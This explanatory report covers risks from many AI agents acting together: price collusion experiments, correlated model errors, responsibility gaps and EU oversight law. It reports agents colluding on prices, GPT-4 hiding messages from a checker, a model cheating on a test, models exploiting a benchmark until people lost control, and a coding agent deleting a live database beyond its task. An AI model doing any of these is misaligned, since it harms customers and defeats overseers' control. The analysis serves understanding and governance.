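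If a shop's agent drifts towards the other side's position in a negotiation, whether or not the other side gives anything up, a customer's agent that never moves could get most of what it wants. Okada and colleagues did not test this, and they used only one model, Llama 3.3. They also asked the agents to divide credit and blame after each turn. After accounting for the distance between partners, they found no relation between how much the agents favoured themselves in these answers and how much weight they gave their partner's interests. Asking agents how they work together may therefore reveal little about how they treat their partners.

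### Agents that set prices

Lee tested collusion with four agents, each running a firm that sold a similar product. Lee told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. They could not communicate, but they saw everyone's prices for the last 20 of 200 rounds. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Competition would bring the price to about 1.33, while a monopolist would charge 2.05. If one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged 2.05, its profit per round would rise from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices could therefore last only if all four agents passed up this gain.

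Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, compared with 72% for Gemini agents and 24% for DeepSeek agents. GPT agents captured none of it, but customers did not benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

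Real shops will not all use the same agent, and differences between agents might make collusion harder. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed a "patient" agent to maximise profit over a long period and a "short-sighted" one to maximise it over a short period.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
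|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee, however, found that mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion, and that adding Gemini agents, which opened with the highest prices, increased it. Only markets with four different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Both studies could be right, because they varied different things. Sellers with different aims or information may struggle to keep prices high, even if sellers using different models do not. The number of sellers is not a dependable safeguard either, since four sellers came close to competitive prices in one study and captured most of the monopoly profit in the other.

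How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. When similar agents saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing occasionally, prices fell towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions could miss that agents are keeping prices high.

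Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. In the *Institutional AI* (2026) experiment, agents chose how much to produce. Lee reports that instructing them not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that agents using GPT-5-mini did respond to such an instruction.

### When every decider makes the same mistake

Agents can also harm people without reacting to one another, if they all make the same mistake. Suppose an honest customer could apply to pay in instalments at any of 1,000 shops, and each shop has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. If the shops' mistakes are independent, about 50 will refuse, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the customer can go to one of the others.

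Now suppose all the shops use one model, which sees the same information for each shop and gives them all the same answer. There is a 95% chance that no shop refuses and a 5% chance that all of them do.

| | Independent shops | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful refusals | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 218 |
| Chance that every shop refuses | Practically zero | 5% |

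Whether the shops decide independently or share one model, 10,000 honest customers would receive about 500,000 wrongful refusals in total. If the shops decide independently, nearly every customer would receive about 50 refusals and could still buy elsewhere. If they share a model, 9,500 customers would receive none, and the other 500 would be refused by every shop.

Partial agreement also matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two shops' mistakes, then:

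standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999ρ))

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 7 to about 69. The shared model is an extreme case, since real shops would give their agents different instructions and have different records of the customer.

### How similar models' errors are

Using models from different companies helps only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

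Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used randomly chosen models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so excluding them was not necessarily an error. The researchers also cite a theoretical argument that uniform hiring can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose the one they like best.

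Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated models' shared prejudice from their agreement about qualifications. They had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants, then changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other. Exclusion rose from 5.6% in the raw models to 17.3% after post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

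Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also made most models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger group. Bone and colleagues contrast this with earlier evidence that discrimination varied widely between employers, which gave an applicant some chance of finding a fairer one.

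### Feedback into norms and training data

If people rely on similar models for long enough, the models could also change what people consider normal. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a possible loop in which developers train models on records of human behaviour, people follow the models' advice, and their behaviour becomes training data for later models. For example, if most shops' agents refuse late claims, customers may stop making them, and a later model would learn from records in which hardly anyone accepts a late claim.

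Developers worry about training models on text that other models wrote, and they can filter some of it out, but filtering would not break this loop because the records would describe what real people did. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that decisions would become more alike, and that people would exercise less judgement of their own and absorb values chosen by a few developers. A society with less varied opinions might also be worse at noticing its mistakes.

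They admit that the evidence is thin. They count advice as delegation only when someone acts on it with little checking or thought, and they say nobody knows how common this is. Most studies measure people's reported use of AI or willingness to use it, rather than what they actually do. Experiments have found that AI can improve one person's writing while making different people's writing more alike, but nobody has studied the full loop. People may also distrust the advice, ask different questions or use models that disagree, and any of these would weaken the loop.

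One test of part of the loop found no clear effect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models' answers to 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth could explain this. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only skilled forecasters in the first few months after the launch, so it is weak evidence about ordinary users who now consult AI every day.

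### What checks on single actions can and can't catch

A person or program that reviews each action can stop some failures that involve several agents. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent. A check that recognised the instruction in any one message could have blocked that message.

Such checks do less to prevent collusion on prices because, as with the rent-setting algorithm, each price can look reasonable. Gradual damage is also hard to notice. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions using the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so an editor comparing each version with the last might let it through.

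Reviewing decisions one by one can also hide a preference that many agents share. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested five models in the role of a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a CV. Each model approved every request that arrived alone. When the models could grant only one of two requests, the three large models favoured people from low-income countries, while the two small ones favoured people from the Global North, broadly the richer countries. Some people may agree with the large models' preference, but a reviewer who saw only the single requests would not know there was a preference to discuss.

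In the instalment example, an inspector at any one shop would find a 5% error rate whether or not the shops shared a model. The inspector would have to compare the same customers' results across shops to tell the difference. Bone and colleagues want regulators to do this for hiring, with standard tests of how closely firms' biases match. Ashery and colleagues similarly call for testing agents in groups. Such tests cost more and may miss combinations that arise only in real use. Comparing real customers' records would also raise privacy problems.

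Human review can still help here, even though it barely changes any one shop's error rate. Suppose a customer applies to ten shops that share a model, and an employee at each shop rereads refusals and reverses one in five of the wrongful ones. Each shop's rate of wrongful refusals falls only from 5% to 4%. But the chance that all ten wrongly refuse the customer falls from 5% to about 0.5%, because ten employees would have to miss the same mistake. This works only if the employees judge independently, and reading the same summary from the model first could anchor them all to its judgment.

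### What many agents could improve

Agents can also check one another, as the critic agent did in the Remote Labor Index, but a checker that shares the first agent's mistakes will approve them. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Anyone using one model to check another therefore needs evidence that the two make different errors. Agents might even work together to evade a checker. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 to try to pass hidden messages to another model, and it did so undetected in 26% of attempts.

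Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly leave out the benefits of many agents, such as helping people cooperate and spreading AI's benefits more widely. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI advice can reach people who can't afford a professional. An agent could tell the customer with the cracked tank that staff can make exceptions to the policy, which otherwise only a persistent customer might discover. But if only some customers have a good agent, refunds may go to them instead of to those with the best claims.

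Sometimes it is better for agents to be alike. The ambulance got stuck because the two models followed different rules, and one shared rule would have let it through. A shared model can also be easier to correct. If 1,000 shops rely on one model that treats older customers unfairly, its developer can fix the problem in all of them with one update, while changing the minds of 1,000 managers could take years. But an update could spread a new fault just as quickly, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues suggest releasing updates gradually.

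## Is anyone responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong?

An update can stop a fault from harming more people, but it doesn't help those already harmed. They may want someone to blame, an explanation, compensation, or just the damage put right. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the courier's record and wrongly refuses the customer with the cracked tank. What the customer can fairly demand, and from whom, depends on which of these is at issue.

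| | What it involves | When someone owes it | After the wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Resentment, criticism or punishment | When they were at fault | Perhaps nobody is to blame |
| Answerability | Explaining and justifying what they did, perhaps apologising | Philosophers disagree about whether it requires fault | The shop can explain and apologise |
| Legal liability | Compensation or a penalty that a court can impose | When the law's conditions apply, which may not include fault | The shop may have to pay |
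| Duty to repair | Putting things right as far as possible | Often without fault | The shop can refund the $180 |

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held morally responsible. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, defines the term slightly more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility people's strong intuitions call for and how much the leading theories can assign. Under this definition, a gap can exist even when some people are partly responsible. A storm that wrecks a house leaves no gap, because nobody could reasonably expect a person to be responsible for the damage.

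Da Silva divides philosophers into those who deny that responsibility gaps exist, those who try to fill them, and a few who would leave some of them open. Da Silva also points out that there can be a gap in blame without a gap in answerability, and vice versa. Some of the disagreement comes from people using one word for both.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Both judgements depend on control, because users who know what a product normally does can control the results, while the manufacturer is responsible when the product does something else.

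Machines that keep learning upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer used a sound learning method, but the lift had since changed its own settings, so nobody at the company could have predicted the delay. The argument can be set out in five steps:

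1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does.
3. Its users may be unable to do so either.
4. The machine cannot take the blame.
5. So a learning machine can do harm for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias does not argue for the fourth step. The article attributes some errors to the machine instead of its designer or operator, but this identifies the source of the errors, not whether anyone could blame the machine. It also treats moral and legal responsibility together, although someone can have one without the other. Matthias thought society would have to face the gap because giving up learning machines was not a realistic option.

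### How well the argument fits language-model agents

Agents make the argument stronger in some ways, because nobody can write out an agent's steps beforehand. Matthias also said that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast or knows more than they do, and the agent at PocketOS, a car-rental software company, deleted the database in nine seconds.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) adds that an AI agent takes instructions from more people than a human agent usually does. While an estate agent acts for a landlord, an AI agent acts for its user, follows its developer's instructions, and may also pick up instructions from a stranger's message. Neither the user nor the developer can foresee everything that will result from these combined instructions.

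Agents weaken the argument in other ways. Matthias's lift changed itself while in use, but a language model usually stays the same until its developer releases a new version. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use. This testing is incomplete if an agent keeps notes or rewrites its own instructions, but people can read those changes. Agents also leave logs of their actions, whereas Matthias thought people could learn what was inside a neural network only by testing its behaviour.

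People also often give up control over agents by choice. Matthias's examples include a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist to check the results. But the shop has employees who could check refusals. If it saves their wages instead, it has chosen to leave nobody in control, and it may be to blame for that choice.

A kind of harm is also easier to foresee than a particular accident. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test. If a company gave it 100 similar tasks, and the risks were independent, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be about 98%. The company could be nearly certain that some task would go wrong without knowing which. Matthias dismisses this sort of knowledge because a statistic about lifts does not guarantee that any one lift will work. That seems too hasty, since people blame a driver with worn brakes for risking a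 crash even though the driver can't predict where it will happen.

These points narrow the gap, but it remains for harms that nobody had good reason to expect, even after careful testing. For example, Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 did not detect how severely the model could misbehave.

### Answering without fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. The argument begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who has taken every precaution but runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but would wrong the parents by calling the death bad luck and refusing to discuss it. The parents may ask what happened and whether the driver took care, and the driver owes them at least a short answer.

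On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when a person fails to do something, the reason for doing it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, failing that, apologise.

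Many people can meet this condition at once. If an engineer's software and an owner's choice of tyres together cause a self-driving car to crash, each must answer for the whole crash, although the one who contributed more may have a stronger duty to respond. Someone whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash, but was never used, does not have to answer for it because they did not cause it.

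Kiener admits that this abundance of responsibility is a problem, because a harmed person can't question every engineer, tester and manager, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. One remedy is for someone to volunteer to answer for the agent's decisions. A shop could name one person who will explain any decision by its agent, so that a customer doesn't have to find out who wrote which part of the software.

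A lorry driver's duty to guard against a kind of harm is easier to identify than a language-model developer's, because everyone knows that lorries can hit people. Kiener assumes that people who develop or use AI must guard against the risks normally associated with what they are doing, but the same model may book restaurant tables, edit databases and advise patients. A developer can't guard against every harm that might follow from such different uses, and it is unclear which harms the developer must answer for.

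One objection is that Matthias's gap concerns blame, so having someone answer for the harm does not close it. Kiener replies that a fair and workable system of answering might remove the need for blame, except when someone's answer reveals that they were at fault. This is convincing for the lorry driver but less so for a company that apologises after every accident and changes nothing, though after repeated accidents the company would probably be at fault in the ordinary way.

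Da Silva describes the philosopher John Danaher's more radical view that some responsibility gaps are worth having. When every option harms someone, leaving the choice to a machine may spare people from having to make it, even if nobody is then responsible. That might apply to a hospital with one bed and two dying patients, but not to the shop, which can avoid the harm by reading the courier's record properly.

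### Many hands

Llorca Albareda (*Uncovering the gap*, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap is a form of problems that long predate AI. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. Da Silva gives the example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might seem a fitting penalty.

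If an AI system can't be responsible for what it does, whether or not it counts as a moral agent, only people can be, and there are usually many of them. If it can be responsible, Llorca Albareda argues, people should understand it through the idea of a responsible group, such as a company. Philosophers already have a name for the problem in either case.

Groups can produce results that none of their members wanted. In a case Da Silva takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three people decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. They will make the cut if a majority accepts each of three conditions. Each person rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the cut, but every condition passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead. Three agents that each settled one part of a refund decision could likewise give a customer a result that none of them would have reached alone.

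A case involving only one person can test the reduction. Suppose a programmer, working alone, trains a model, builds an agent and runs it with every reasonable precaution, and the agent still deletes a stranger's files in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The programmer has no one to share the blame with, but still lacks knowledge and control in the way Matthias describes. The two problems therefore seem distinct in principle.

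Hardly anyone makes an agent alone. One company trains the model, another builds the tool, a third hosts the data and a fourth gives the agent its task. Llorca Albareda's account probably fits most real accidents, and it suggests familiar remedies, such as deciding in advance who is in charge of what. Llorca Albareda also accepts that AI adds something new, because people now have to answer for enormous collections of data and for the criteria used in training, and because there are far more of these systems than there were of older technologies such as ferries.

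### The people behind the agent

Others think the phrase "autonomous agent" is part of the problem. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that an agent's work is human action carried out through a computer. People choose the goal, permissions, limits and stopping conditions. The program may then act in ways nobody expected, faster than anyone can follow, but Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy".

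In Fenoglio's argument, being accountable means taking part in a practice of making commitments, in which others can challenge you, demand reasons and impose consequences. An agent doesn't join that practice by producing better text or completing longer tasks, so improvements in ability can't transfer responsibility to it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in that practice.

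Fenoglio applies this to an incident in July 2026, in which models under evaluation combined unforeseen exploits to do well on a benchmark. People temporarily lost control of the models, but people had also set the goal and configured the permissions, and human institutions answered for the breach. In Fenoglio's view, people can lose control of a model and still be accountable for what it does.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the ethical risk to people shifting responsibility away from themselves. It reaches this conclusion by comparing AI with artificial servants in old stories, such as the Golem of Jewish legend and Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth. Like modern agents, these servants have delegated authority, limited autonomy and some way for people to stop them. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026)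 points to organisations' more recent choice to let agents delete databases, advise patients and write legal documents before laws and regulators were ready.

This view usefully corrects statements like "the agent deleted the database", which leave out everyone who made the deletion possible. Even an agent's tendency to cheat reflects human decisions about how to train it and whether to buy it. But the argument shows only that blame can't pass to the machine. Matthias could agree and reply that this is why there may be nobody left to blame. Showing that a person is responsible requires naming them and saying what they should have done differently. "Humans set the goal" does neither when one person set the goal, another set the permissions, and neither knew what the other had done.

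### Could the agent itself be responsible?

The best argument for holding an agent responsible compares it to a company. A company has no body or feelings, but people blame companies and courts punish them, partly because companies make decisions and can change in response to criticism. Agents' behaviour also responds to something like reasons. In the toner experiment described earlier, models' choices changed with the size of the fine and the chance of an audit. If responsibility depends on responding to reasons in the right way, it is not obvious why software could not be responsible.

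Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. The agent's thoughts must mean something to it, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's text.

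A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the system then typically picks one partly at random, so the same request can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not free choice, because an act is free when it belongs to the agent, not when it is unpredictable. A model can also produce an argument for keeping promises and later one for breaking them, without treating either conclusion as binding.

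Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but randomness at one level doesn't rule out choice at another. Random activity in a person's nerve cells would not show that the person never chooses. Inconsistency isn't decisive either, since people constantly contradict themselves. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nothing has meaning for the model itself. Keshet argues, among other reasons, that models learn from relations between words without experience of the world. Critics who think meaning depends on how a system functions will not accept these reasons, and watching what agents do seems unlikely to settle the matter.

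The practical objections to blaming an AI are easier to assess. Da Silva notes that an AI can't pay compensation if it can't own money. The PocketOS agent wrote a full confession, but this neither penalized the agent nor restored any data. Blaming the agent could also let the companies behind it escape criticism. Da Silva reports a compromise from the philosopher Christian List, in which someone else must accept strict liability (liability without fault) for an AI that doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility.

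Krook describes the criminal case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. A chatbot can't be an accessory under current law because it has no legal personality and no guilty mind.

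Krook expects harder cases, in which an agent commits a crime by hiring people through freelance websites. Each person might do one innocent-looking errand without knowing the plan. Krook thinks punishing the agent would be unsatisfying and impractical. The proposed alternative is strict liability for users and hired workers who ignore commonly known risks, and separate offences for developers.

### The person who clicked "approve"

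People can still blame someone when it is unclear who is responsible, and that person may be in the moral crumple zone mentioned earlier. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the moral version instead protects the system's reputation, while the nearest human takes the blame.

Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists three of Elish's cases: operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots, and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself in Arizona in 2018 when it struck and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and Bainbridge warned that people do this kind of job badly.

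Approval requests can put users of agents in the same position. Suppose Cursor, the coding tool, had asked a PocketOS employee to approve the deletion and had displayed the warning "This will permanently delete the live database and its backups". An employee who approved it would have known the relevant facts and could have refused, so most people would fairly blame that employee.

Suppose the request had shown a long command that identified the storage volume only by its ID number. Suppose also that it was the fiftieth request of the afternoon, and the agent had written that it was fixing a login problem in the test environment. The employee could still have refused but would not have known of a reason to, and the log would record an approval in both cases.

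Tiredness and unclear wording only partly excuse the employee. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that the arrangement was more at fault than any one tester. But people can still be blamed for a common failing, as drivers are for speeding, and the employee could have asked what the number referred to. The employee should bear some blame, but less than whoever relied on the fiftieth click as a safeguard.

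*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) finds a similar problem in the review of code written by agents. As agents produce more code, people keep approving it but understand less of it. Adding automated checks widens this gap because reviewers then rely on them. The paper recommends assigning responsibility for whole batches or systems instead of individual decisions. At the shop, this could mean that a manager answers for the refund process and has time to study its results. The manager would also need the power to switch the agent off, or the shop would only be shifting blame to a more senior employee who lacked control over the agent.

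### Who answers for the deleted database?

Four companies played a part in the loss of PocketOS's data. Matthias's conditions, control and knowledge, apply differently to each.

| Company | What it could control | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Where it kept the access token and its backups | That an agent might use a token it could read, though Crane did not know this one could delete live data |
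| Cursor, the coding tool | Which limits on the agent it enforced and which it only wrote down | That a written rule might fail to stop a destructive command |
| Anthropic, the model's developer | How it trained and tested the model | That the model might overstep, but probably not this deletion |
| Railway, the hosting company | What a token could do, whether deletion needed confirmation, and where it stored backups | That someone would eventually delete live data by mistake |

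There is no responsibility gap at Railway, because its system did exactly what Railway had designed it to do. A tired employee with the same token could have caused the same loss, and existing ideas about responsibility would cover that case. They also cover PocketOS's lack of a recent backup elsewhere. If Matthias's gap exists here, it concerns only the agent's decision to use the token, which neither Cursor nor Anthropic could have predicted in detail. Even then, Cursor might have enforced a limit without knowing when it would matter.

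On Kiener's view, all four have to answer for the data loss, because they contributed to it and plausibly had some duty to guard against such losses. PocketOS has to answer to the car-rental companies, which did not choose the agent. Anthropic's duty may be weaker, because it was further from the decisions about tokens and backups. Crane took responsibility towards customers by spending Saturday rebuilding bookings, whatever PocketOS's share of the fault.

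Llorca Albareda's account treats the deletion much like the ferry case. The data would probably have survived if the token had not been stored, if the agent had not guessed, or if Railway had asked for confirmation. It is therefore hard to name one culprit, though we can easily list what each company should change. Fenoglio would object to Crane's title, which presents the agent as the one that destroyed the data and confessed to it. Crane's account mostly avoids this mistake by blaming Cursor and Railway. Holding the agent responsible would add a fifth party, but the rental companies would get nothing beyond the confession they already have.

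Railway could recover the data without the companies first agreeing on who was to blame. The drivers who had arrived to collect their cars are harder to help, because nobody can return the time they lost that morning.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

Legal rules on agents remain incomplete. A June 2026 policy brief from the Association for Computing Machinery, described in Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, found that neither the White House's policy framework nor guidance from American and allied cybersecurity agencies fully settled who is accountable for agents. General law still applies, however, and often holds someone liable without settling whether anyone is morally responsible.

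The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot, but the facts resemble the shop's case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger who had bought tickets after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

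The tribunal rejected this argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information, not an action that software took by itself. Because the tribunal based its decision on the airline's carelessness, the case also doesn't show whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would be liable.

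California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not make them automatically liable. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If the rental companies sued in California, neither PocketOS nor Anthropic could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but both could still argue that Railway was at fault.

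The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to filling the gap by making manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive protects only individuals and does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS even if the deletion had happened in Europe a year later.

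Liability may also leave open who is morally to blame. As Da Silva points out, making a company pay does not make it blameworthy, and people who want an apology from someone truly at fault may still feel that something is missing. The customer with the cracked tank would probably be satisfied with $180 and a truthful explanation, but someone whom an agent had wrongly refused medical treatment probably would not.

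## Can a legal duty of human oversight keep people in control?

Liability law mostly deals with harm that has already happened. Lawmakers also try to prevent harm by requiring people to oversee AI systems during operation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this oversight for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. Governments are also discussing whether to require human control over weapons.

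### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mostly binds the provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

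Suppose the shop lets customers pay in instalments and uses an agent to judge whether each applicant can afford to. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the shop's overseer to:

- understand what the agent can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the agent's output correctly
- override or reverse the agent's decisions, or choose not to use it
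- stop the agent safely, with a button or something similar.

The shop must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive the second check for police and border control. The instalment agent might need only someone who monitors it and can step in, which is close to what Anthropic recommended to regulators.

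### Which agents it covers, and when

The Act classifies systems by their purpose. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list. The list includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The instalment agent would therefore probably be high-risk. The agent that refuses a refund for the cracked tank probably would not be, however autonomous it is, so Article 14 would not help that customer.

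On November 16, 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger safeguards on uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

An agent that can do almost any office job is harder to classify. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Companies often sell agents as able to do almost anything,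 so many agents could count as high-risk under the draft guidelines.

If a provider excluded high-risk uses and the shop used the agent to judge credit anyway, the shop could become responsible for the provider's duties. It might be unable to meet them because it can't redesign the agent. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

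None of these oversight duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. The draft guidelines also describe an exemption for systems already on the market by a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. Developers replace the models inside agents every few months, so much depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

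### Green's objection

A duty to oversee an AI system assumes that people can do so. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concludes that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

Some of the policies restrict only decisions that involve no person. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". On a literal reading, an organisation could avoid the restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision.

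Other policies rely on people to override the algorithm, but people often do this badly. Green cites a study in which London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When judges in parts of the United States overrode an algorithm, they frequently did so to detain people it had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

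The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none define it. They expect overseers to understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in which automation bias persisted after training. But staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

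Green worries more that an oversight rule can lead to the approval of a system that should be rejected. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court was concerned about the score's errors and biases, but expected judges to correct for them. It also upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score unless it changes some sentences, and the safeguard then depends on judges knowing when to ignore it.

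The people who chose the system may also escape criticism. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the plan. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

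### Making supervision part of the design

Much of Green's evidence concerns people who had to supervise systems others had already designed. A duty on the provider could change the design. The preamble to the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override. The instalment agent's provider could, for example, show the overseer an applicant's records before the agent's recommendation, and hold each refusal for a day so that the overseer can reverse it before the applicant hears of it.

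The draft guidelines also close the loophole that Green found in the GDPR. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a high-risk system would still be high-risk if a person were added to the process, because its purpose would not change.

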